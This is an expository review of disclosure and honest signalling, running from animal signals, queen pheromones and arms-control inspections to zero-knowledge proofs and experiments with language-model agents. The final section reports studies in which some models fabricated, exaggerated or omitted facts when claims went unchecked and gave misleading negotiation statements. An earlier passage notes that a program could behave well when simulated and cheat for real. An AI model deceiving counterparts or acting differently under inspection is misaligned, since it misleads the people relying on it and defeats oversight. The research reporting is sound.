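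The evidence that animals punish false signals is weaker than the theory requires. Lachmann and colleagues themselves call the bib example somewhat contentious. Fraser reports that Searcy and Nowicki, in a 2005 book on animal communication, knew of no documented case of animals retaliating against individuals they recognized as persistent deceivers. This is compatible with the bib example, because a sparrow can attack a bird whose bib doesn't match its strength without remembering any earlier deception.

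Maynard-Smith and Harper also ask why a receiver would take on the burden of punishing. The dean who paid to check departments had the same problem and needed commitment to solve it. A sparrow may not need commitment, because a strong bird that challenges a weak one with a large bib can also take the weak bird's food.

Punishment also makes mistakes harmful. If sparrows often misread each other's bibs, they will have damaging fights even when no bird is bluffing. Lachmann and colleagues conclude that selection should then favour clearer signals.

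Lachmann and colleagues apply the same reasoning to human language. In their example, a man asks a relative for food using six words: "goat", "rabbit", "apple", "one", "two" and "three". If honesty depended on the cost of each word, saying "two" would have to cost enough to stop a man who needs one goat from asking for two. But nobody would then bear that cost to ask for two apples. If listeners punish lies, the cost can attach to the whole sentence instead, and the individual words need not be costly. When interests conflict, punishment that depends on checking may therefore have to come before a rich language. They describe their argument as a sketch and leave the punishers' motives to future work.

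Listeners also need to punish only lies that help the speaker. If a car does 20 miles per gallon, a buyer will resent a dealer who said 30 but not one who said 10.

### Do animals treat a missing signal as bad news?

The 2018 model by Biernaskie and colleagues assumes that females take a male with the smallest possible signal to be of the lowest quality, which is close to skeptical belief. The lowest-quality male doesn't exaggerate at all, just as the seller of quality 1 has nothing to gain by disclosing. But none of the deer, spider, crab and sparrow studies described above tested how animals interpret a signal that a rival could have given but didn't.

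Many indices, such as a crab's claw, can't be used to test for unraveling because the animal can't withhold them. A stag's roar is more promising because the stag can stay silent. An experimenter could compare how rivals treat a silent stag of unknown size with how they treat one whose roar reveals that he is small. The experiment would also have to rule out reasons for silence other than hiding small size, such as exhaustion.

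### Do queens control their workers or inform them?

In many colonies of ants, bees and wasps, most workers don't reproduce while a fertile queen is present, partly because of chemicals she produces, called queen pheromones. In 1993 Laurent Keller and Peter Nonacs asked whether these pheromones are a means of control or an honest signal. If they are a means of control, the queen uses them to suppress workers' reproduction against the workers' interests. If they are an honest signal, workers hold back because they pass on more of their genes by helping a fertile queen. According to *Identification of a queen primer pheromone in higher termites* (2022), biologists traditionally favored the control hypothesis and now tend to favor the honest-signal hypothesis.

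The two hypotheses predict different rates of evolution. Brunner, Kroiss and colleagues (2011) explain in *Queen pheromones in Temnothorax ants* that control should lead to an arms race in which workers evolve resistance and queens evolve new chemicals, so the chemicals should soon differ widely between species. Honest signals should change more slowly. *The origin and evolution of queen and fertility signals in Corbiculate bees* (2015) reports that chemicals of one class, long-chain alkanes, stop workers from reproducing in a bumblebee, three ant species and the common wasp. This similarity between distant relatives fits honest signalling better than an arms race.

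For the pheromone to be an index, an infertile insect must be unable to produce it. In *Hormonal pleiotropy helps maintain queen signal honesty in a highly eusocial wasp* (2017), Oliveira, Vollet-Neto and colleagues gave worker wasps a substance that mimics juvenile hormone. The workers developed a queen-like chemical profile and overproduced known queen pheromones. This supports the idea that the same hormone controls both fertility and the signal, which would make the signal hard to fake. A mutation that separated the two effects could still allow an infertile wasp to produce the signal.

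McAfee, Alcazar Magaña and colleagues (2024) found in *Differences in honeybee queen pheromones revealed by LC-MS/MS* that older honeybee queens had more of three pheromone components than younger queens. The level of one of these components also rose with the mass of the queen's ovaries. The blend therefore seems to reflect a queen's age as well as how many eggs she can lay.

Workers rely on the queen's signal, but they also act against other workers that lay eggs. In the common wasp, the queen marks her eggs with one of her pheromones, which lets workers recognize and remove eggs laid by other workers, a behavior called policing. In two ant species, workers that lay eggs produce chemicals that give them away, and other workers attack them. *Effects of juvenile hormone in fertility and fertility-signaling in workers of the common wasp Vespula vulgaris* (2021) describes a similar risk for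 wasps, since reproductive workers smell more like queens than other workers do.

Genetics can explain why workers bother. Males in these species develop from unfertilized eggs, so a worker's relatedness is ½ to her own son, ¼ to the queen's son, ⅜ to a full sister's son and ⅛ to a half-sister's son. If the queen has mated equally with n males, a worker's average relatedness to other workers' sons is

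⅛ + 1/(4n).

This is less than ¼ when n is above 2. Each worker would then rather lay eggs herself, but would prefer the queen's sons to those of other workers. Policing can therefore benefit the workers who do it. It also reduces what a worker can gain by reproducing secretly, a temptation that an honest queen signal alone wouldn't remove.

### Do shared interests or shared signals make one body?

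Cells in a body have much more closely aligned interests than members of a colony. In a 2015 paper, Stuart West and co-authors argue that aligned reproductive interests play the main role when groups evolve into new individuals. Most animal bodies grow from a single fertilized egg, so their cells are genetically identical apart from mutations. A liver cell leaves no descendants, but it helps sperm or egg cells that carry the same genes. On this view, communication between cells is reliable because they share this interest and a cell would gain nothing by misleading its neighbours.

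Michael Levin proposed in 2019 that cells act as a single body largely because of how they share information. Gap junctions are channels that connect the insides of neighbouring cells and let electrical and small chemical signals pass directly between them. A cell can tell that a signal reaching its outer surface came from outside, but a signal that arrives through a gap junction carries no mark of its origin, so the cell can't distinguish it from one of its own. Levin argues that connected cells therefore lose their separate memories and pursue larger, common goals. He suggests that cells cut off from this network can return to acting for themselves, as in cancer. Honesty is hardly an issue in this account, because connected cells have no private information to misreport.

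Cells in an ordinary body share both their genes and their signals, so we can't learn which matters more by studying ordinary bodies. Researchers would need to vary the two separately, for example by comparing gap junctions with a channel that carries the same signals but marks where they came from.

| | Signals carry no mark of origin | Signals carry a mark of origin |
|---|---|---|
| Genetically identical cells | Both views predict unity | Aligned interests predict unity, Levin's view predicts weaker unity |
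| Unrelated cells | Levin's view predicts unity, aligned interests predict conflict | Both views predict conflict |

Simply blocking the gap junctions would not be enough. It would stop cells from coordinating even if their interests were perfectly aligned, and it might harm them in other ways.

The experiment would also have to last many generations. Unrelated cells joined by gap junctions might act as one body at first, as Levin's account suggests. But a mutation that let some cells reproduce at the others' expense could spread by selection, even if no cell could tell its own signals from its neighbours'. If such mutants repeatedly took over mixed groups but not groups of identical cells, shared signals would explain how cells act together, but the arrangement would last because of aligned interests. If mixed groups stayed united for as long as groups of identical cells, aligned interests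 would be less important than West and co-authors believe.

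## How can an agent prove one thing without exposing another?

A stag that roars to prove its size also reveals its position. Evidence often reveals more than the sender wants to prove, and the extra information can do enough harm to make silence the better choice. The sender can then try to make sure the other side won't misuse what it learns, or look for a proof that reveals less.

### Inspectors who see too much

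*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates the problem with two countries on the verge of war over territory. It adapts the example from *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (Slantchev and Tarar, 2011), which explains how disagreement about relative strength can lead to war.

Suppose the territory is worth 1. Country 1 makes a final offer of a share to country 2, which accepts or fights. In a war, the winner takes the whole territory and each country loses 0.1 from the fighting. Only country 2 knows whether its army is strong, with a 0.7 chance of winning, or weak, with a 0.3 chance. Fighting is therefore worth 0.6 to a strong country 2 and 0.2 to a weak one, and each accepts any offer of at least that much.

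If country 1 offers 0.6, both types accept and it keeps 0.4. If it offers 0.2, a weak country 2 accepts and country 1 keeps 0.8, but a strong one fights and country 1 gets 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. When the chance of strength is q, the low offer brings country 1 an average of

0.8(1 − q) + 0.2q = 0.8 − 0.6q.

This is more than 0.4 when q is below two thirds, so country 1 makes the low offer. War then breaks out if country 2 is strong, even though fighting wastes 0.2 that the two countries could have shared.

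A strong country 2 could prevent the war by letting inspectors assess its army. But the inspectors would also find its weak point, which is at one of two locations. Country 1 doesn't attack without knowing which, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. Once it knows the location, it attacks. Suppose country 2 loses 0.05 from the attack. A strong country 2 then gets 0.6 by fighting and 0.55 by admitting inspectors, so it keeps them out.

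Even the slightest harm would have this effect, because the strong country gains nothing from disclosure. Country 1 makes the final offer, so it keeps everything the two save by avoiding war, much like the seller who sets his price after a buyer proves what she would pay. In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, an earlier version of the paper, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) claim that a strong country with no weak point would prefer to prove its strength. With these payoffs it would be indifferent, and it would need a slightly better offer to prefer disclosure.

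### Disclosing only to a partner who is bound

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure, in which country 2 reveals its information only to a counterpart that is verifiably bound to respond in a certain way. Each player submits a commitment device, a binding rule that can depend on the other players' devices and that determines both what the player does and to whom it discloses its type. Under its device, country 2 admits inspectors only if country 1's device binds country 1 never to attack the weak point and to offer 0.7 to a strong country and 0.3 to a weak one.

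| | Strong country 2 gets | Weak country 2 gets | Country 1 gets against a strong country | Country 1 gets against a weak country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Conditional disclosure | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Country 2 gains 0.1 whether it is strong or weak. Country 1 gains on average only if country 2 is more likely to be strong than weak. Otherwise country 1 would rather make its usual low offer, but country 2's device can remove that option by rejecting every offer from a country that hasn't submitted the agreed device. Country 1 would then get either 0.2 or 0.6 from war, in each case 0.1 less than from the agreement.

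This agreement is not incentive compatible, because a weak country 2 would gain 0.4 by posing as a strong one. In 2013 Forges found that commitment devices that can't disclose verified information can support only incentive compatible outcomes. If country 2 could only state its strength, a peaceful agreement would have to give both types the same share, since the weak type would otherwise claim the larger one. That share would have to be at least 0.6, the generous offer country 1 didn't want to make. Inspection removes this constraint because a weak country has no strong army to show.

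The general result is a folk theorem, the game theorists' name for a theorem that a very wide range of outcomes can arise in equilibrium. An outcome must meet two conditions. It must be feasible, meaning that some plan of action, possibly a random one, produces it. It must also give each player, whatever its type, at least what that player could secure if all the others joined forces to punish it. If x(t) is what type t gets from the agreement and τ is the punishment, the second condition is

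x(t) ≥ max over actions a of E[u(t, a, τ)],

where u is the player's payoff and the average is over the other players' types. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that with conditional disclosure, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those that meet both conditions.

To prove that every such outcome is an equilibrium, suppose everyone submits the same agreed device. The device discloses its owner's type only to players who have also submitted it, and it carries out the agreed action if everyone has. If one player submits something else, the others still disclose their types to one another, so they can coordinate the punishment, but they tell the deviator nothing. By the second condition, the deviator gets no more than the agreement would have given it. The same punishment works against every type, so the others don't need to know the deviator's type. Conversely, no equilibrium can give a player less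 than the second condition requires, because that player could do better by ignoring the agreement and choosing its best action.

The punishment relies on keeping the deviator uninformed. In a 2012 model by Peters and Szentes, devices disclose their owners' types unconditionally. This leaves the punishers open to exploitation, so the model supports fewer outcomes.

The rule "I will disclose if you will" could also leave two devices checking each other endlessly. The agreed device avoids this by checking whether the other device is identical to it, but it therefore rejects a different device that would behave the same way. DiGiovanni and Clifton also describe a program that instead checks what other programs would do. To avoid an endless loop, it discloses unconditionally with a small probability ε. A cheat can then gain at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about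 2% of that payoff when ε is 1%.

In another of their examples, two firms bid for a prize and each pays its bid, win or lose. Each firm's value for the prize, s, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In one equilibrium, neither firm discloses its value, and each bids s²/2 and earns s²/2 on average. If both disclosed their values and the firm with the lower value agreed to bid nothing, the other could win with a token bid, and each firm would expect to earn almost s², nearly twice as much. Each would like to claim the higher value, so the agreement depends on proof. It also comes at the expense of anyone who collects the bids, so conditional disclosure can support collusion as well as peace.

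The theorem assumes that every player can prove its exact type and that all players trust a shared source of random numbers. It also assumes that the devices are binding and that each can respond to the others before anyone discloses anything. The players also have to settle on one of many possible agreements. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the transparency and ability to commit that the theorem requires, and they present it as an ideal to work towards.

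Country 2 would need none of this if it could prove its strength without revealing its weak point. Country 1 could then treat a silent country as weak, and unraveling would be possible again.

### The same conflict in arms control

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states seldom agree to limit their weapons when both sides would save money. Each side's fear that the other will cheat in secret doesn't fully explain this, because a state could dispel that fear by giving inspectors enough access, and one still has to explain why it doesn't.

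In their model, one state may arm and another monitors it. To deter cheating, monitoring must be likely enough to catch it, which sets a minimum level of openness. But monitoring must not give the second state such a military advantage that it would rather attack than keep the agreement, which sets a maximum. An agreement with inspections is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. If inspections revealed only whether the first state was complying, the two states would always reach an agreement in this model, however tempting it was to cheat. As in the war example, the obstacle is that the inspecting side can't credibly promise not to use what it learns.

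Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on a 2018 study by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Full verification would have meant inspecting the palaces where he lived and the office that concealed the weapons programs and ran his personal security. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Like the sceptical buyer, senior American officials took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, but Iraq had another reason to keep inspectors out.

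Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. Spies could easily count warships because they took years to build, mostly in the open. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspectors, and Britain feared they would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen. France might then have stopped relying on Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

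In the early 1980s, the United States proposed that inspectors have access to any missile-related facility at any time, then concluded that it couldn't accept such inspections itself. Later in the decade, it proposed intrusive inspections at only one production facility. It also devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the facility was a banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union then agreed on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated a class of land-based missiles.

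These cases fit the theory well, but Coe and Vaynman chose them, and negotiators may have cited secrecy when they had other reasons to refuse. The sensor also may not have been the main cause of the missile treaty, because Soviet leaders had come to believe that their military's objections had more to do with bureaucracy and incompetence than with real secrets.

More powerful technology doesn't necessarily help. With the missiles, it helped to use a sensor that revealed less. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, a 2021 article on satellites and artificial intelligence in arms control, points out that tools that improve monitoring can also improve espionage. A commentary in War on the Rocks applies the same reasoning to verifying agreements about AI.

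### How to prove something about a hidden number

Cryptographers can make proofs even narrower when the secret is a piece of data. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2026) begins with a seller who wants to commit to a price without revealing it in advance. The buyer states the most he would pay, and he buys at the seller's price if it is no higher than that amount. Otherwise, the seller must prove that the price is higher and reveal nothing else.

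Suppose the price is a whole number of dollars from 0 to 7. The seller first makes a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. She writes the price as three binary digits and seals each one separately, using a large prime and two public numbers, g and h. To seal a 0, she picks a secret exponent ρ and publishes the remainder when she divides g^ρ by the prime. To seal a 1, she does the same with h^ρ.

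For example, with g = 2, h = 3 and the prime 23, both 2⁵ = 32 and 3² = 9 leave a remainder of 9. A buyer who sees a 9 can't tell whether the envelope contains a 0 or a 1, but a seller who has found both exponents can open it either way. With large enough numbers, nobody knows a practical way to find both on an ordinary computer, so the seller can open each envelope in only one way. The envelope hides its content however much computing power the buyer has, but it binds the seller only as long as she can't do this calculation. A large quantum computer could probably do it, so cryptographers have developed alternatives based on other problems.

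Now suppose the buyer would pay at most $2. The seller must prove that the price is at least $3, which is 011 in binary. This is true exactly when

- the first or second digit is 1, and
- the first or third digit is 1.

A price of $3 satisfies both conditions because its last two digits are 1, and any higher price does because its first digit is 1. To keep the price hidden, the seller has to prove each condition without showing which digit makes it true.

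She does this with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the other side that a statement is true and reveals nothing more. In the simplest case, she proves that one envelope, C, contains a 1 by proving that she knows an exponent ρ for which C = h^ρ. She picks another random exponent, r, and publishes h^r. The buyer tosses a coin to decide whether to ask for r or for r + ρ, and he can check either answer against the published numbers. A seller who knows ρ can always answer, but one who doesn't can prepare for only one of the questions, because anyone able to answer both could subtract one answer from the other and find ρ. She therefore fails half the time, and her chance of passing 20 rounds is about one in a million. The buyer learns nothing about ρ, because each answer by itself is a random number.

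Canetti and colleagues use a more elaborate procedure from 1994 to prove that at least one of several envelopes contains a 1 without revealing which. They then show that a seller can commit to any mechanism (a rule that turns people's reports into an outcome) and prove that she followed it without ever disclosing it. She can also prove that the rule has certain properties. For example, suppose she charges one price for a half chance of winning an item and a second price for the other half. Buyers have no reason to misstate how much they value the item if and only if the first price is no higher than the second. The seller can prove that the prices meet this condition without revealing either one.

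Each side has to trust its own software, but not the other side. Both rely on the assumption that certain calculations are too hard for the other to do, and a cheat still has a tiny chance of succeeding by luck.

But the proof covers only what the seller has put into the envelopes. A country could seal its tank count and prove that the count exceeds 1,000, but no calculation can show that the tanks exist. Somebody still has to count them, or both sides have to trust an instrument, as they did with the missile sensor. The parties must also agree on a precise statement to prove, such as "the price is above $2" rather than "this army is strong". Canetti and colleagues call this a main obstacle to applying zero-knowledge proofs in practice.

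A proof that reveals only one fact doesn't help an agent who needs to hide that fact. In *Feigning Weakness*, Slantchev considers a strong country that would benefit from surprise if war broke out. It may pretend to be weak while bargaining, even though proving its strength would get it a better deal. Even a proof that revealed nothing except the country's strength would tell the enemy what the country wants to hide.

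Cryptographic commitment is also weaker than the commitment game theorists usually assume. If the seller breaks her own rule, the buyer finds out, but she can still refuse to hand over the goods. Someone has to be able to punish her, or the buyer has to be able to walk away.

### Lawyers, inspectors and sealed boxes

An intermediary can verify facts about the world that a calculation can't, and then report only the answer. Goethe tried this to learn how much his publisher valued one of his poems. He gave his lawyer a secret minimum price, and the publisher had to make an offer without knowing it. Canetti and colleagues, citing a 1998 paper by Moldovanu and Tietzel, report that the lawyer told the publisher the price, so the publisher could offer exactly that amount.

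Arms inspectors from a neutral body could in principle report only whether a state is complying. Both sides would have to trust them to report violations, keep everything else secret and resist infiltration. Coe and Vaynman note that the United States reportedly infiltrated UNSCOM, the United Nations body that inspected Iraq. A state that expects infiltration will treat neutral inspectors as if they worked for its enemy.

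Trusted hardware replaces the intermediary with a machine whose owner can't read or alter the program running inside it. Some chips can also sign a statement identifying the program. DiGiovanni and Clifton imagine AI agents that place copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies can read each other's full code but can't act outside the box. They tell the original agents only the actions and disclosures that each agent's device has selected. If a copy tries to send out anything that another agent's device has withheld, the box deletes its contents.

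The agents no longer need to trust a mediator's judgement, but they do have to trust whoever designed and built the box. A hidden flaw could expose every agent's secrets at once. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that secure multi-party computation might help. These cryptographic methods let several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their data. Neither the box nor the computation can check whether the data describe the world correctly, and nor can a zero-knowledge proof.

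### Is this the program that will act?

When agents are computer programs, each can in principle read the other's code to check how it makes decisions. But the code may also contain the private information that the agent wants to disclose only on certain conditions. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest building agents in separate modules, so that they can show how they make decisions without showing what they know. This may be difficult with a neural network, whose parameters may not divide into such modules. Agents from different developers may also be unable to understand each other's commitments. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also argues that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical.

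Even readable code is useful only if the agent actually runs it. An agent could show its counterpart a harmless program and then run a different one. Cryptography can solve part of this problem. The agent could commit to a program in advance and attach to each action a proof that this program chose it, just as the hidden-price seller proves that she applied the price she sealed. The counterpart could then refuse any action without a valid proof.

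This works for offers, contracts and other actions that need the counterpart's consent. Country 1 could prove that its offer of 0.7 came from the agreed program. But it also promised not to attack the weak point, and country 2 can't stop an attack by demanding a proof first. Even if country 1 proved that the agreed program never ordered an attack, another program or a general could still order one. Trusted hardware has the same limitation, because a chip can show which program it is running but not that its owner has no other machines.

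An exact copy of an agent can also mislead if it can detect when another agent is inspecting it. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, programs simulate one another before they act, and a program that detected it was in a simulation could cooperate there and then cheat in the real game. DiGiovanni and Clifton prevent this by hiding from each program how many layers of simulation it is in. That is easy to assume in a model, but a real program might find other clues that it is being simulated.

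## How do language-model agents behave when claims can be checked?

Many software agents now run on large language models, which take instructions in ordinary language, so researchers can set up a disclosure game by telling one agent to persuade and another to judge. The results often differ between models, even those from the same company.

### A job application that is half checkable

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) introduces MixTalk, a game in which the receiver can check some of the sender's claims. The sender sees 12 or 24 facts, each with a grade from 0 to 4. In the recruitment version, the facts describe a job applicant. The receiver can check half of these, such as a coding test score, but not the rest, such as teamwork. In two other versions, the facts describe a medical insurance claim and a used-car listing.

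The sender states as many grades as it likes, truthfully or not, and adds a short cover note. The receiver can then pay to check facts, with a limit of two to eight depending on the version. Finally, it estimates every grade, including any the sender left out.

The sender wants accurate estimates of some facts and high estimates of the others, and the receiver knows which are which. Where the sender wants accuracy, it earns 1 if the estimate is exactly right and 0 otherwise. Where it wants a high estimate, it earns the estimated grade divided by 4. The payoffs are

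sender = weighted average of these earnings − cost of claims

receiver = 1 − weighted average error − cost of checks.

Some checks are unreliable. If a reliable check contradicts even one of the sender's claims, the sender earns nothing and still pays for its claims, while the receiver is scored as if all its estimates were right.

Mahmud and colleagues measured how senders misled receivers. Omission is the weighted share of facts the sender left out. Fabrication is how far its claims about checkable facts were from the truth, and exaggeration is the same for uncheckable facts. For receivers, they measured pessimism about missing facts. If wᵢ is the weight of fact i, μᵢ is the grade the receiver would expect before hearing anything and eᵢ is its estimate, then

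pessimism = Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − eᵢ), summed over the missing facts.

Five models each played both roles, against each other and against themselves, with 90 rounds per pairing at each game size. The table shows the averages for games with 12 facts.

| Model | Sender's score | Omission | Fabrication | Exaggeration | Receiver's accuracy | Cost of checks | Receiver's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
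| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 |

### Where the senders lied

Kimi, Grok and GPT-5 mini misstated uncheckable facts more than checkable ones. In one recruitment round, Grok reported the lowest grade for the applicant's work evidence, and a check confirmed it. Grok also claimed the highest grade for job readiness, delivery speed and teamwork, which the receiver could not check.

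GPT-4.1 mini made no false claims but left out about half the facts. It scored 0.47, not far below the 0.53 scored by Kimi, the most successful liar.

Mahmud and colleagues isolated the effect of checking by changing the rules for one pair, with Grok as sender and GPT-5 mini as receiver. When the receiver couldn't check anything, Grok fabricated and exaggerated much more. When the receiver automatically saw the true grade of every fact Grok mentioned, Grok largely stopped fabricating and left out unfavourable facts instead. Even with these omissions, the receiver's estimates were most accurate under this rule and least accurate without checks.

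### Did receivers treat omissions as bad news?

With 12 facts, average pessimism ranged from 0.03 for GPT-4.1 mini to 0.10 for Grok. Senders left out only about 28% of the facts by weight, so even a receiver that assumed the lowest grade for every missing fact would have had a low score. That score would be about 0.14 if grades run from 0 to 1 in this measure, as they do in the payoffs, and the expected grade was about halfway up the scale. So some receivers did mark down missing facts.

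With 24 facts, senders left out about 59% of them, and the same receiver would have scored about 0.30. Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini scored −0.01, 0.00 and −0.02, which means they treated missing facts as average.

These results don't show that the models are naive about silence, because the receiver's instructions told it to fall back on the expected grade if it had no relevant information about a missing fact. The sender also had to give something up to make a claim, so an omission could have an innocent explanation. People under-reacted to silence in the secret-number game even though neither reason applied.

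The results from the games with changed rules are harder to reconcile with the theory. GPT-5 mini was more pessimistic about missing facts when no claims could be checked than when every stated grade was sure to be true. Unraveling predicts the opposite, but this result comes from a single pair of models.

In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave language models evidence from historical London trials and asked how likely the defendant was to be guilty. The estimates of large models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 roughly followed the laws of probability. However, the prosecution eventually showed all its evidence, so the study didn't test how models interpret silence when they are the receivers.

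The secret-number game would be a cleaner test, as long as the receiver's instructions left open what a blank report means.

### Why were good senders poor receivers?

Mahmud and colleagues say that models that are better senders tend to be worse receivers, which they see as a trade-off between attack and defence. With 12 facts, Kimi scored best as a sender and second worst as a receiver, while Gemini scored worst as a sender and second best as a receiver.

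The table suggests a more mundane explanation. A receiver's score is its accuracy minus what it spends on checks, and accuracy barely differed between models. Kimi's estimates were as accurate as GPT-5 mini's, but it scored lower because it spent more on checks. As a sender, Gemini left out half the facts and wrote notes that scored about 1 out of 5 for persuasiveness, while every other model scored nearly 4. GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles, and if we include it, sender and receiver scores aren't negatively correlated.

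Mahmud and colleagues also tried to improve Grok as a receiver without retraining it. They took the highest-scoring of the five receivers in each round and calculated how often these winners checked each claimed fact and how much the winners spent. They added these figures to Grok's instructions, along with a spending limit 25% above the winners' average, and had Grok judge the original messages again.

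Grok's average score rose by 0.8% with 12 facts and 6.5% with 24. Most of the gain came from spending less on checks, with no loss of accuracy. The experiment reused the senders' old messages, so they couldn't respond to the change. A sender that knew Grok was checking less might have lied more.

### Can a model tell a proof from an assertion?

A secure box like the one DiGiovanni and Clifton imagine helps agents share secrets only if the agents can tell they are inside it. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten models play a seller whose potential buyer asks about an invention. Another model scored from 0 to 1 how much the seller revealed.

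| What the seller's instructions and tools indicated | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| The environment is not secure | 0.30 |
| The environment is secure | 0.45 |
| The environment is secure, and a check confirms it | 0.47 |
| The environment is secure, but a check fails | 0.09 |

On average, the bare assertion accounted for almost all of the effect on disclosure, and a successful check added very little. But the effect of a successful check varied widely between models. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure from 0.24 to 0.64 but lowered disclosure by GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5. A failed check reduced disclosure in all ten models.

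The environment was never secure, and the "check" was only a line of text reporting a result, so it would have been reasonable for a model to distrust it. But the models that trusted the bare assertion did so on even less evidence.

### When nobody can check

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models the role of the manager who wants slightly more money than her project needs. Under the theory, a manager with a bias of 0.12 can convey only whether her need is low or high. The models instead usually stated the true figure plus the bias, so a manager who needed 0.50 asked for 0.62. A receiver who notices the pattern can subtract 0.12 and learn the truth. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff rather than to be honest made almost no difference.

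This serves both sides well, although Hasani Balyani and colleagues treat it as a strategic failure. The sender's typical loss at this bias was about 0.016, whereas it would be about 0.050 in the most informative equilibrium. But the arrangement isn't stable, because if the receiver always subtracts 0.12, a manager who adds 0.24 gets exactly what she wants. The study used a statistical procedure as the receiver, so it didn't test whether a model would spot the pattern.

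Models were much less candid when they haggled over groceries. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. One side knew both the lowest price the seller would accept and the highest price the buyer would pay, while the other knew only its own limit. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, rated the informed side's honesty between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale where 0 means outright lies, 1 means misleading but technically true, and 4 means helpful even against its own interest.

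Despite these misleading claims, the informed side got the smaller share of the gains in all five models. When both sides were Claude Sonnet 4.6, a seller who knew both limits got 29% of the gains and the buyer got 70%. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the informed side made concessions towards the other side's ambitious opening demands.

In Galanis (2026), *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, three agents with different private clues trade a security that pays either 1 or 0. Letting them post public comments didn't make the final price more accurate. The theory predicts that rational traders would reveal all their information through trades even without comments, so this result isn't strong evidence that communication is unhelpful. The agents' public comments were shorter than their private notes in 99% of markets. Galanis calls this hoarding, although a short comment can still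 contain the important fact.

The agents also revealed their clues more often in rounds 3, 6 and 9, even when the market lasted nine rounds. They seemed to act as if the game were about to end, then went back to withholding their clues. Galanis takes this as a sign that they weren't planning ahead. He ran the first markets in January 2026 and more in April with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The newer models did better on the three easier puzzles but not on the hardest, where they were less often confidently wrong and more often undecided.

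Messages can also change behaviour without conveying any private information. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), four small models exchanged one non-binding sentence before each round of games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Agents switched their action in 18.9% of rounds with messages, compared with 63.8% without them. Much of this drop came from two models, Qwen 2.5 and Granite 3.3, which switched almost every round without messages. Steadier behaviour is useful to a partner, but it doesn't show that the agents did what they said they would.

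### Agents that give too much away

Disclosure requires both honesty and judgement about what to withhold. In the board game The Chameleon, every player except one, the chameleon, knows a secret word. Each player says one related word, and then everyone votes on who the chameleon is. A chameleon who is identified can still win by guessing the secret word, so the other players must prove to each other that they know the word without revealing it.

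In *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025) had four copies of GPT-5 play a game in which three players knew which of 16 words was the secret and the fourth, the chameleon, did not. The informed players caught the chameleon 64% of the time but never won, because their hints were so obvious that the chameleon always guessed the word. They could have won 23% of games by ignoring the secret word and always voting for the same player, since that vote is right one time in four and a chameleon with no hints misses the word 15 times in 16.

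Telling the models to be more secretive barely helped. In open models, whose internal workings researchers can alter, Karabag and colleagues found a direction in the internal state that corresponded to secrecy. Pushing the state further in that direction made the models conceal more. The models seem to represent the difference between a revealing hint and a vague one but not to use it well.

A follow-up paper, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026), found that models' internal representations of a game's hidden facts were more accurate than the models' reports. A receiver's stated estimate may therefore understate what it has inferred from an omission.

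### When full information makes trade worse

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested what would happen if proof worked perfectly and every agent knew the others' exact values, by giving this information directly to agents built on ten recent models. In one market, three buyers and three sellers each submit a single price. Agents built on Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 94.6% of the possible gains from trade when they knew only how the others ranked, but 64.1% when they knew everyone's exact values. For Grok 4.7, the figures were 97.4% and 62.1%. When agents knew the exact values, sellers asked for more above their costs and buyers offered less, so some pairs missed trades that would have benefited both.

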